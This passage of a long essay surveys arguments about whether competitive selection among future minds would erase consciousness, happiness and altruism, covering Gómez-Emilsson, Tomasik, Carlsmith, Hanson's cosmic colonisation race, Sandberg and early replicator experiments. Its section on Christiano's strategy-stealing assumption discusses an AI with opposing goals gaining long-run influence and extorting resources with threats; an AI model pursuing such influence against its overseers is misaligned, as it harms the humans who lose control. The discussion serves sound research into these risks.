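His forecast doesn't need all of these. He says the truth of open individualism matters less here than people's ability to experience it as true, which might make them more cooperative. He doesn't need universal Darwinism either, only strong selection on the minds in question. The pleasure principle is hard to reconcile with the definition. If every conscious mind acted to improve its own valence, none could be indifferent to it, so the principle must be limited to humans and similar animals.

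In his formalism, an intelligence wants a system *s*, such as a brain or a program, that turns inputs *i* into outputs *o* under physical constraints *c*. The system has an efficiency, *e*(*o* | *i*, *s*, *c*), and a valence for each input, *v*(*s* | *i*). The intelligence combines these into a utility, *U*(*e*, *v*), and picks the system with the highest average utility over the inputs it expects. For a pure replicator, *U* depends only on *e*. For an altruistic intelligence, good experiences also raise *U* and bad ones lower it.

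The simplest way to combine efficiency (*e*) and valence (*v*) is *U* = *e* + *wv*, where the weight *w* represents how much the intelligence cares about valence. Suppose system A has an efficiency of 100 and a valence of −5, while system B has an efficiency of 98 and a valence of +5. Then *U* is 100 − 5*w* for A and 98 + 5*w* for B. A pure replicator has a *w* of zero and picks A. An agent with a *w* above 0.2 picks B, giving up two units of efficiency for ten units of valence.

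However, the formula averages valence, so it counts very different experiences as equally bad. A's valence of −5 might mean constant mild discomfort, or it might mean no feeling at all on 99% of inputs and a valence of −500 on the rest.

If each lineage's growth per period is proportional to its efficiency, users of A will outnumber users of B by about 7.5 to 1 after 100 periods from an equal start. Gómez-Emilsson concludes that only pure replicators are likely to remain in the long run, provided that an intelligence's chances of reproducing don't depend on its altruism. A small advantage might be enough to break this condition. If customers paid 2.1% more for work done on system B, its users would multiply slightly faster than A's. He points out that much of today's economy consists of people paying for good experiences, that many people are altruistic, and that happy people tend to be more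 productive.

Gómez-Emilsson doubts that such rewards would last. If only one of two similar environments rewarded altruism, the other would produce more efficient minds, which might become able to invade and destroy whatever provides the reward. This step assumes that greater efficiency would make minds better able to conquer, and that the altruists could not prevent it by defending themselves together. As a remedy, he suggests looking for environments in which rewards for altruism are so basic that similar environments without them would collapse.

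The condition may hold for some minds and not for others. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep helping one another even in a competitive future, because cooperation makes them more successful. He has doubts about whether concern for the powerless will last, including concern for "suffering subroutines", parts of programs that might suffer. System A would probably be among the powerless. Nobody would need its goodwill, so a user who ignored its valence would lose nothing.

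### What consciousness does

Researchers do not agree on what consciousness is for, even in animals. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the introduction to a special journal issue on the question, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) remark that the field has largely avoided it. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) reports no agreement among leading researchers about the function of consciousness or its basis in the brain.

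*Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) sets out three possibilities, which have different consequences for redesigned minds. Consciousness may be an adaptation, and would then last until something else did the same job with fewer resources. It may be an inseparable part of another adaptation, and would then last as long as that adaptation did. Or it may be a useless by-product, which can persist for as long as minds keep the process that produces it. A designer who replaced that process could end all experience without any change in behaviour to reveal the loss.

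Fitch and colleagues argue against the by-product view. Natural selection acts only on the effects that mental processes have on behaviour, so if consciousness evolved because it was useful, it must change what animals do. Some philosophers imagine "zombies", creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. If an animal needs to feel pain to learn to avoid the place where it was hurt, a zombie would fail to learn this and would therefore behave differently from a person. Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that defenders of the zombie argument could accuse them of assuming their conclusion. Even if Fitch and colleagues are right about animals, machines might learn to avoid harm without feeling anything, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers.

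Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, explain why machines might differ from animals. A brain imagines a scene using some of the same circuits it uses to see one, and in animals those circuits can also trigger ancient automatic reactions such as fight or flight. A Jurassic mammal that pictured a predator while planning its route would have reacted as if the predator were there, unless its brain could tell imagined scenes from the present one. Sritriratanarak and Garcia call this ability experiential awareness, and conclude that a machine built without the old reflexes would not need it, however intelligent the machine was.

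Sritriratanarak and Garcia's conclusion is about a function, and they take no stance on feeling. A machine that plans would probably still need that function, because it would have to keep its picture of the present apart from its predictions. In their model, reasoning starts from an estimate of the current state of the world with the reasoner in it, which is already close to their definition of experiential awareness.

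In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) offers biological support for the idea that intelligence can exist without feeling. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual part of the brain, can respond to objects they report not seeing. Humphrey takes this as a model for the minds of most animal species, which he believes process information without feeling anything. In his account, feeling evolved long after brains developed a "global workspace" that makes information available to many mental processes at once. But he also argues that having a conscious self brought animals crucial psychological benefits. Blindsight is also a limited skill, which patients usually use only when somebody asks them to guess.

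*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. Vision and some emotional processes might operate without experience, but the paper argues that feeling could not, because feeling is conscious by its nature. If this is correct, any mind that guides itself by feelings has experiences. Selection could still favour minds that guide themselves in some other way.

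These disagreements may be partly about different kinds of consciousness. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks*, LeDoux (2025) distinguishes three kinds in humans, which may have evolved differently and have different functions. If so, selection might preserve one kind and lose another. For example, a future mind could keep a detailed awareness of itself but never feel pain.

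### What a hypercompetitive world would contain

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith imagines a world in which selection constantly favours "locust-like" values, which prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Carlsmith thinks it may be too bleak to guess, as many do, that everything else would wear away and leave identical, mindless replicators. Unlike real locusts, the winners of a long contest between advanced civilisations would have to be superintelligent and keep learning.

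Carlsmith suggests that any intelligent agent that can model itself and the world and observe its own thoughts may be conscious to some degree, though he regards this as an open question. In the *Consciousness and Competition* interview, he says that consciousness should be widespread if it comes with self-modelling, because almost any capable agent needs a model of itself. He sees much less reason to expect it if it is a by-product or only one of several ways to solve the same problems. He compares this second case to building a machine with wings and a beak without understanding flight. The machine would look like a bird but probably wouldn't fly.

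Carlsmith is less hopeful about other good things. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but he finds this harder to believe. Some people hope efficient things will be beautiful, as gazelles are, but he does not find missiles beautiful. Cooperation could survive where it is advantageous, though this would not protect the weak. The world might at least be varied, with strategies constantly changing as in an ecosystem. People might then feel about it roughly as they feel about nature today, which some love and others find appalling. He still thinks the outcome could plausibly be bad enough to justify some limits on competition.

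A member of Carlsmith's audience questioned whether such a world would need much intelligence, since a superintelligence might find it most efficient to release a simple blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith replied that rivals and new problems would eventually favour clever agents, but conceded that this depends on the competition. Consciousness could thus persist in a few controlling minds while unconscious machinery used most of the resources.

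### Pleasure, pain or both

If consciousness did survive, much would depend on which experiences were useful. Pleasure and pain evidently helped human genes to spread, but evolution tried only a small range of possible brains. Gómez-Emilsson considers what might happen if designers could search more widely. Fully optimised minds might have no use for consciousness. Alternatively, differences in pleasure might be more useful than any alternative, in which case pure replicators would create enormous amounts of bliss without caring about it. He says that such luck would probably make him believe in a benevolent God. If only differences in pain gave an advantage, the result would tend towards hell. He thinks it much more likely that pleasure and pain would each be useful in some contexts.

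| Outcome | What would lead to it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | Unconscious designs do the same work at least as cheaply | Self-modelling may always bring experience |
| Mostly suffering | Painful states work best for most tasks | The advantage of punishment in learning depends on the task |
| Mostly pleasure | Pleasant states work best, or parents and designers choose them | Those who copy minds for profit may not care how they feel |
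| A mixture | Pleasure and pain each suit some tasks | Nobody knows what the balance would be |

In his 2008 talk *The Reproductive Revolution*, the philosopher David Pearce expects future experience to be mostly pleasant because he thinks parents will increasingly choose their children's genes. Mood depends partly on an inherited set point, to which people return after good and bad events. When Pearce informally asked people what set point they would want for a child on a ten-point scale, most chose 8 or 9, and a surprising number chose 10. Parents want happy children for the children's own sake and because happy children are more fun to raise and more likely to succeed. Billions of separate choices could therefore raise the average set point without any central plan, though Pearce calls this speculation.

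His mechanism is selection by people who care about the result. It would be much weaker for software workers, because their owners would copy whichever earned the most and would select for happiness only to the extent that it made the workers better at their jobs.

Pain also helps people avoid injury. Pearce acknowledges that children born unable to feel it are liable to life-threatening injuries, and he suggests two ways to replace it. People could rely on devices that detect damage without feeling anything, or they could keep their feelings but move the whole scale upwards, so that "wonderful" and "not-quite-as-wonderful" guided them as pleasure and pain do now. The first method would undermine any claim that selection guarantees pleasure. If a device can avoid harm without feeling pain, another device could presumably pursue goals without feeling pleasure, and people would keep pleasure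 only because they valued it.

Shifting the whole scale of feelings upward is hard. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik describes an example from Len Schubert. A robot that enjoyed looking after its injured leg would try to get injured, and one that enjoyed narrow escapes would look for danger. If the designer raised every feeling until none was negative, but the robot still yelled for help when hurt, it's unclear that the pain would be gone. Tomasik agrees, because he thinks experiences depend on how a mind functions, so relabelling them doesn't change them. He doubts that a working civilisation could eliminate pain completely, but he thinks it could greatly reduce it, since people with very different typical moods can do the same kinds of job.

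He also suggests why animals have both pleasure and pain. If strong feelings use energy, it takes less energy to make fire painful than to make everything except fire pleasant, and less to make food pleasant than to make everything except food painful. Experiments on learning show that whether reward or punishment teaches better can depend on the task. Rats that had to choose between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. With two options, "wrong" also identifies the right answer. A study of people sorting items into four categories, where "wrong" gives less information, found no difference between the two kinds of feedback. These experiments measured learning, not suffering or enjoyment, so they are only indirect evidence about valence.

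Carl Shulman argues in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) that designed minds need not share the imbalance between pain and pleasure found in evolved ones. A deadly injury may be more painful than sex is pleasurable because an animal loses more offspring by dying than it gains from one mating. A civilisation that wanted to create pleasure for its own sake would not face this constraint, and Shulman assumes by default that a unit of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. Knutsson (2017) disputes this, though he accepts that future beings could feel more of both than humans can.

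Competition might leave few resources for deliberately creating pleasure or suffering. A commenter on Shulman's post pointed out that selection would work against anyone who spent much on pleasure for its own sake. The commenter added that if some powerful groups did care about pleasure, their rivals could extort resources from them by threatening to create suffering. Pleasure and suffering would then be more likely in the same futures.

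### Can anyone measure valence?

These comparisons assume that valence has a scale and a zero point. Gómez-Emilsson assumes that valence is an objective property that anyone could compute, but calls this highly controversial. Adding 10 to the valences of systems A and B makes them +5 and +15, but an agent still prefers B only when *w* exceeds 0.2, because the difference between the valences is the same. Whether A suffers or just enjoys itself less than B therefore can't be inferred from users' choices between them. The zero point matters when an agent is deciding whether to run a system. With the original figures, an agent whose *w* was above 20 would rather leave A switched off.

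Tomasik describes a similar result for simple programs that learn from rewards. If such a program has a fixed lifespan, adding the same amount to every reward does not change its best behaviour, so selection on that behaviour could not push its rewards above or below zero. If the sign of a feeling corresponds to something real, it must be some other feature of the mind, such as the separate brain systems for reward and punishment that Tomasik suggests animals have.

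The measurement also depends on a theory of which things are conscious, and Gómez-Emilsson compares three. Behaviourists look only at what a system does, and he cannot see how they would calculate its suffering. Functionalists look at the algorithm a system runs, but there may be no single correct way to identify that algorithm. He favours the view that experience belongs to the physical material itself. If so, two systems might do the same thing in the same way while only one of them is conscious.

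Selection could not favour consciousness in such a case. Carlsmith imagines two brains that run the same program, one made of gold and the other of silver. He argues that if the gold brain is conscious, the silver one almost certainly is too, since nothing in the program checks the metal. If he were wrong, competition would favour whichever metal was cheaper. Gómez-Emilsson avoids this problem by proposing that conscious states process information more efficiently than the alternatives. His example is Pearce's theory that consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain. Gómez-Emilsson concedes that this theory seems "exceedingly unlikely" on the face of it, but values it because experiments could test its predictions.

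### Suffering without competition

Most of these worries concern what competition would do to minds, but Tomasik argues that ending competition would not necessarily resolve them, even if a single power controlled the future. Such a power might run detailed simulations of Earth's evolutionary past, including all the animal suffering, on an astronomical scale. It might also use programs that learn from something like pain. Suffering seems to help animals learn quickly, and this would remain true without rivals, although speed would matter less. Having no rivals would let the power choose system B without risk of falling behind, but it would not make the power care, and the power would still choose A if its *w* were below 0.2. Tomasik is nonetheless more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, because it would waste less on conflict and leave more room for mutually beneficial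 exchanges.

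## Can agents with other goals keep up with pure growth?

Anyone who chooses Gómez-Emilsson's system B for its better experiences falls behind rivals who don't. The economist Robin Hanson expects all behaviour that doesn't serve reproduction to lose out in the same way. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that evolved creatures with brains should act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than their rivals in the long run.

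Few people consciously aim to have more descendants. Their values are a jumble of habits and desires that served their ancestors well enough. Hanson thinks a simple, abstract goal would guide a mind better than such a jumble when its surroundings vary. He therefore predicts that, with enough further evolution, humanity's descendants will know that they value having more descendants. He expects this of artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and calls it one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

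In Hanson's view, different institutions would change only which tactics selection favours. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who gained influence over the government. If mobs punished anyone who broke their norms, it would favour those who pleased the mobs. People may choose to pursue their current values, but tendencies like theirs will then become a "declining fraction of future behavior". For example, if building useful bridges leaves people with fewer descendants, civilisation gains some bridges now but has fewer people inclined to build them later.

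A group can grow in number even as its share of the total declines, as the arithmetic of compounding shares showed. Hanson adds in a note that there may be many possible equilibria, including some in which maximising reproduction also happens to serve other values. He suspects this would be hard to maintain for long.

### Growth first, spending later

The main reply to Hanson is that people with other goals can postpone them. Tomasik recounts a 2013 argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that anyone who cares about the far future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever the resources are for. If a rival were filling the universe with copies of himself, someone who wanted to fill it with happy people would do better to secure a good share of it before starting. The two would behave alike until one of them began using resources for a final goal, so selection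 could not favor either before then.

On this view, selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, but one spends less, so that his wealth grows by 4% a year while the other's grows by 1%. After a century, the first is about 19 times as rich as the second, whatever either of them wants the money for. A selfish investor may even be at a disadvantage, since a person who wants comforts for himself has to spend the money while he is alive.

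The selfish seem to have done better throughout history, and Christiano's explanation is that animals, including humans, rarely plan far ahead. People who like helping others do it right away, while those who like power pursue it and soon end up in charge. Parents also can't choose their children's values, so even a far-sighted person has no reliable way to pass on a plan. Minds that could plan over millennia and design their own successors would face neither obstacle.

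Carl Shulman had applied similar reasoning to space in 2012. He imagined one civilisation that wants to fill star systems with happy people and another that wants only to expand. The first could expand at almost full speed until it reached the most distant galaxies it could, and only then start creating happy lives. Its probes would have to carry instructions for this, but they would already be carrying huge stores of astronomical and technical data. Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would delay their arrival by about four days after a journey of 10 billion light years.

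This reply works only if there is a time when growth stops mattering. Creating happy lives uses up resources whenever it begins, so if colonization could go on forever, a patient altruist would have to wait forever or fall behind. Shulman's altruists avoid this because the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. According to Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), even travel at the speed of light could not reach anything now more than about 15 billion light years away. Once someone has claimed the last reachable galaxy, extra speed gains nothing. The altruists must still hold on to what they have claimed and keep their values through billions of years in which they hardly act on them.

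Tomasik accepts that patience could save some altruism, but less than Christiano expects. Only strategic altruists, who put off helping, would keep up, whereas much of today's altruism comes from emotions that he considers spandrels, or evolutionary by-products. He also doubts that caring about the next million years gives people much advantage over shrewd people with shorter horizons. Corporations and the rich already have great influence over governments, and he doesn't see how thinking about the distant future would help anyone displace them. Even if shaping the first very capable AI systems were the decisive step, rich egoists would invest in those systems too.

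Egoists can also become patient, since someone who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care about events millions of years away. Tomasik therefore expects altruists to remain a minority, in roughly the proportion found among powerful people today. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds that even if people with good values gained outsized influence, they might fail to make the future go well, because so many unknown factors will affect it.

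### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano later stated the idea more exactly in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with opposing goals controls the other 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gained influence as effectively as the AI did, each would end up with as much influence over the future as the AI, and humans would keep their 99%.

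This argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, relies on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an equivalent strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. Christiano requires flexibility because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

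Copying works best for gathering resources. If one AI makes money by trading shares, an AI that works for humans can trade the same way and put the profits in a different account. Copying works less well for strategies that depend on allies. A majority can easily copy a small group whose members do business mainly with people who share their values, but a minority can't copy a strategy that needs a majority's numbers.

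Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first, which he considers the most important, is that people may be able to build intelligent AI systems but not choose the systems' goals. Building one would then help only people who happen to share those goals. The assumption could also fail if 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it, because the other 99% have no equivalent threat to make. And a group that doesn't care whether the world survives can take profitable risks that others avoid.

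People also spend most of their resources on the present. If the AI in Christiano's example devoted everything to long-run influence and humans devoted a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of the total would be about 9% instead of 1%. He considers this a one-time advantage, which the majority could reverse by taxing savers. But this holds only if people set aside their tenth and let it grow. If they kept drawing on it, the gap would widen every year, as it did between the two investors.

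Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in a comment on the essay that people can't copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that they wouldn't have to choose the strategy themselves. They could ask their own AI to acquire influence on their behalf and make sure they stayed in control of it. His reply depends mostly on the first item in his list, whether people can build an AI that would do that.

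Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to use. On the essay's page, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation, and their median answer was 28%.

### Values that are themselves an advantage

In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks writers on competition often confuse. The first is a contest that leaves everybody worse off than they need to be. Two countries may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would prefer small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. An agreement could end the arms race, and both countries would want one. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements. The second problem arises when competition favours one side because of what it values, and these agreements do nothing for people whose values put them at a disadvantage.

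Suppose two civilisations are racing through space, and each burns 30% of every galaxy it takes in order to reach the next one sooner. If both slowed down equally, they would divide the galaxies as before but have all of each one left to use. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would accept that deal, since it would have more material to make them from. A civilisation with locust-like values would refuse, because it wants to consume galaxies as fast as possible.

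A bargain needs an outcome that both sides prefer to the contest, and none exists here. The two civilisations might still agree on a border, but the one with locust-like values would agree only if it expected to get less by fighting, and it would then burn everything on its own side. Restraint wouldn't set an example for it either. Carlsmith compares such restraint to cooperating with a computer program that always defects, or with a leopard.

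Carlsmith considers this the most worrying way for strategy-stealing to fail, but he lists several others. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that depends on lying. The most competitive way to run a society might involve suffering or tyranny. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but he regards this as a small sample of the possible political systems. People who want to protect fragile biological humans give their enemies something to threaten. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others.

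Two more items on the list are disadvantages of being careful. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value can save the resources needed to check them. An agent that never stops to reflect can act sooner, even if it is making a mistake by its own standards. Shulman's patient altruists would have both disadvantages, since they have to preserve one purpose over billions of years and would want to be sure it was the right one.

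Several of these disadvantages could also affect agents with bad values. When an audience member raised this, Carlsmith agreed that bad values can come with scruples or vulnerable dependants too. He also admitted that it is slightly unfair to test the assumption against a value system invented to break it. It would be surprising if no possible rival had any advantage, so the practical question is whether the dangerous ones will arise. There may also be no single ranking of competitive strength, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

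Hanson's evolved descendants would be close to the dangerous kind of agent, because they would value power or growth for its own sake rather than as a means. Carlsmith sees a general pressure toward such values, since they may give an agent an advantage. But a good strategist who wants power for some other purpose will usually make the same choices as an agent who wants it for itself. Their choices differ only when further growth uses up more resources than it will ever return, as when burning a whole galaxy gains a slight increase in speed.

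### A race through space

Hanson modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Spacecraft that he calls seeds land at "oases" such as stars. Each seed founds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. Colonists choose how long to stay, how far and how fast their seeds fly, and how well to protect them against dust and radiation. The number of seeds from one colony that reach the next destination is:

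*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

*R* is the amount of resources the colony has left after setting aside the fixed amount that launching takes, *C* is the amount each seed takes, and *A* is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the trip. For example, if a colony has a million units left, each seed takes 100 units and one seed in 1,000 survives, *G* is 10.

Colonies that multiplied tenfold with every hop could not stay at the front for long, because a rival could launch once it had only a tenth of the resources, still replace itself, and pull ahead. Selection favors earlier launches and faster flights until *G* falls to 1, when on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found a colony. Everything the colonies produce then goes to replacing seeds lost on the way, which leaves nothing for leisure, art or happy lives.

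Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up rather than settle down. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The trunks stand for resources that can't support rapid growth, which might include most starlight. Slower colonists with other values could follow and live on these. Hanson allows for such later waves and says they are perhaps the model's most serious omission. So even his bleak model does not imply that the fastest growers would consume everything.

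The result depends on a lack of coordination. In a later account of the same frontier, Hanson (2008) writes that the colonists' character will depend on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They would have to coordinate early. In a March 1998 message to Wei Dai, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the others grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

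A small difference in speed can matter a great deal. Suppose one lineage expands at 80% of the speed of light and another expands 1% faster, and ignore the expansion of the universe. The slower lineage takes 1.25 billion years to reach a point a billion light years away, and the faster one arrives about 12 million years sooner. If both left the same star on the same day, the faster lineage would be first everywhere. If the slower one left 1,000 years earlier, it would be first only within about 80,000 light years, which is less than the width of the Milky Way.

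The result changes if the lineages start in different places. If their home stars are 10 light years apart, the slower lineage arrives first only within a sphere about 1,000 light years across. If they are a billion light years apart, that sphere is larger than the reachable universe, and the slower lineage arrives first in nearly half of the region both can reach. A 1% disadvantage is therefore ruinous against a neighbour but fairly minor against distant aliens. With Shulman's disadvantage of one part in a trillion, even neighbours would divide the reachable universe almost equally.

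Whether anyone could go 1% faster by burning more resources depends on how fast the others are going. Sandberg calculates that if a civilisation makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and turns the rest into energy with perfect efficiency, the probes can fly at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. An *f* of 0.6 gives 80% of light speed. To go 1% faster, the civilisation would have to lower *f* to about 0.589, which uses another 1.1% of its resources as fuel. A patient altruist could easily match that. Above about 99% of light speed, no amount of fuel can make a probe 1% faster.

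Dust and radiation may set a lower maximum speed. At high speed, a grain of dust hits a probe with the energy of a bomb, and the thin gas between the stars acts as a beam of protons. Heavier shielding helps, but it also takes more energy to accelerate. Once both sides' probes are flying as fast as they can survive, burning another galaxy doesn't make them any faster.

The length of stops can affect how fast colonists spread more than their flying speed does. Suppose colonists make hops of 10 light years at 80% of light speed and spend 40 years at each star, roughly the time Sandberg allows for putting a new system's resources to use. Each hop takes 12.5 years, so they advance at an average of 19% of light speed. If they cut each stop to 30 years, they advance almost a quarter faster. In Hanson's model, selection favors this kind of haste. With hops of a million light years, the same cut would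 make almost no difference.

Sandberg therefore objects that Hanson's result relies on short hops and many generations. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), he and Stuart Armstrong describe how a civilisation could use a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. The probes would then settle the stars in each galaxy in the same way. This would take only a few generations, so selection would have little effect.

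Fewer generations would also help the colonists keep their purpose. Crossing a billion light years in hops of 100 light years takes 10 million generations. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of losing the instruction to create happy lives, fewer than one lineage in 20,000 would still have it at the end. After two or three generations, almost all lineages would still have it. Shulman expected error-correcting codes to make accidental changes extremely rare, but the codes would not prevent colonists from deliberately changing their goals.

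In Sandberg's analysis, whoever starts richer also has an advantage. If two groups set off from the same place at the same time and know each other's plans, the group with more resources can match every probe its rival sends and give its own probes more energy. A rich majority with humane goals could therefore beat a small group with locust-like values, as long as the majority acted together.

One of Sandberg's examples shows how copying would work. A group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. A poorer rival would need 361 years by the direct route, but it can arrive in 214 years by settling nearby stars first and using their resources. The richer group could have done the same, and he calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake.

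Reflection is harder to fit into such a race. A group that spends a century deciding what it wants can still be the first to reach a point a billion light years away if the delay lets it travel about one part in ten million faster. If everyone already travels at the maximum possible speed, the group can't make up the lost century. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raises the separate danger that a rush to launch probes would disadvantage people who want to think first.

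Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, but he sees risks. Rivals at the speed limit might launch enormous numbers of probes in the hope that one gets through first. Distant colonies could also ignore any rules, so bad rules at the start might lead to great waste. In an earlier paper, Sandberg and colleagues estimated that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰, because computation takes less energy in a colder universe.

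### Holding on to what one has claimed

Altruists who wait for the race to end must still have resources when it does. Sandberg assumes they would, because a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could destroy its resources before an invader took them. The invader would then have used resources on the attack and gained none. He notes that this threat might not deter an invader that wanted something other than resources.

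Locust-like values may or may not be an exception of this kind. A scorched-earth policy would deny the resources to an invader that wanted to consume them itself, but an invader that only wanted them consumed, no matter by whom, would still get what it wanted. The threat to destroy a region must also be believable, and owners who cared about the people living there might not be willing to carry it out.

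Carlsmith often hears that defenders would clearly have the advantage in space, but he is not confident of this. If attackers had the advantage, a small garrison could not protect a galaxy, and altruists would have to keep putting resources into weapons instead of happy lives. They couldn't negotiate an end to this arms race with a rival that liked building weapons for its own sake.

A commenter on the talk is more optimistic, putting the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at "perhaps like 80%". The commenter estimates that leaving locust-like values unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. That figure follows if all value is lost when attackers have the advantage and none otherwise.

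The second of those conditions is doubtful, because a strong defence protects only what its owner has already reached. In the example of neighbours who differ in speed by 1%, the slower lineage could be secure in its sphere of 1,000 light years and still lose the rest of the universe. If rivals with locust-like values took half of the empty galaxies even where defenders had the advantage, the expected loss would be 60% rather than 20%. The 20% figure is reasonable only if patient altruists can keep up in the race to empty galaxies, as Shulman and Sandberg suggest they could.

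The commenter also describes vacuum decay, a danger that no border could stop. In this hypothetical event, empty space would fall into a state of lower energy, and the change would spread at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. If a small group anywhere could trigger it, every civilisation's survival would depend on restraint or policing in all the others. The commenter thinks vacuum decay and the rush to launch probes could cause destruction comparable to that from locust-like values, and wants precautions against such values while nobody knows whether defenders would have the advantage.

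## Experiments with evolving molecules, programs and AI agents

Hanson's colonists and Shulman's patient altruists are hypothetical, but real replicators have competed under controlled conditions since the 1960s, first in test tubes and later on computers. Most were far too simple for researchers to learn much about pleasure or pain from them. But the experiments show which features selection removes, which it keeps, and how much the experimenter's choices affect the result.

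### RNA that only had to multiply

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are a strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and include instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the strand. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put this RNA in a test tube with ready-made enzyme and the building blocks for new strands. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, gradually cutting the interval to five minutes so that the strands the enzyme finished copying first contributed most to the next tube.

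After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce working viruses. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme was making RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight and, because the strands were shorter, producing new strands about 15 times as fast.

Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, report that the strand kept 550 of its original 3,600 units. Later accounts often give more extreme figures. In Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, the strand shrinks from 4,500 units to 220, and in *Viruses and Evolution* from 4,217 to 218, a loss of about 95%. The figure of 218 probably belongs to a different variant, which Spiegelman's laboratory sequenced in 1973. Both accounts also describe the experiment's 74 transfers as generations. Each transfer moved about a twelfth of a tube, so the RNA had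 to double between three and four times per transfer to keep up its numbers, or about 270 times in all.

Sotala treats the result as a warning about minds. Human nature suits the constraints that people live under, such as having separate minds and being unable to rewrite their desires. As technology removes these constraints, minds that drop whatever they no longer need could outcompete the rest until nothing recognisably human remains. Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers are one of Sotala's examples.

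The comparison has a limit. The strands could lose the gene for their enzyme only because the experimenters kept supplying the enzyme. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the strands also had to keep the parts that the enzyme recognises. An upload that had outsourced its arithmetic and language would likewise depend on its suppliers, and something in that economy would still have to do those tasks.

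Levisohn and Spiegelman then changed the conditions in the tube. When they cut the supply of one of the four building blocks to 1% of normal, they obtained a strand that doubled in 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 minutes for a variant of about the same length selected only for speed. Another strand evolved resistance to a chemical that interferes with copying. It doubled in 2.0 minutes when the chemical was present, compared with 4.1 minutes for its parent. The two were equally fast without the chemical. Once the unnecessary genes were gone, selection improved the strands in ways that had little to do with size.

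The starting molecule may matter less than the conditions. *Viruses and Evolution* describes experiments by the chemist Manfred Eigen that started with enzyme and building blocks but no RNA. Replicating RNA could still form spontaneously, and it evolved into strands similar to Spiegelman's.

The outcome is very different when RNA has to provide its own enzyme. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, used strands that carried the enzyme's gene. They supplied the machinery for making the enzyme from that gene, but not the enzyme itself. In each of 240 rounds, they let the strands replicate for five hours inside tiny water droplets in oil, diluted them fivefold and stirred the droplets together.

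Some strands lost the gene, as Spiegelman's had, and became parasites that relied on enzyme from other strands. But they couldn't replace the strands that carried the gene, because then there would have been no enzyme. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* holds that such parasites inevitably appear even in the simplest replicating systems, and that compartments like the droplets help hosts survive by limiting the parasites' spread.

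By the end, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted, and the enzyme from one host copied all five. Two more runs, started from the population at round 76, also produced several coexisting lineages. When Mizuuchi and colleagues restarted the system with one type of strand from each lineage, one host soon disappeared, but the other four types lasted for at least 22 rounds. A feature that puts its carriers at a disadvantage can therefore survive among rivals that lack it if the rivals depend on those carriers.

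### Parasites in a computer's memory

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to see evolution start from something other than Earth's chemistry. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of small programs. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions that only measured its own length, reserved a block of memory that size and copied itself there. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time. Random mutations changed their code, and once the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, starting with those that were old or made many errors.

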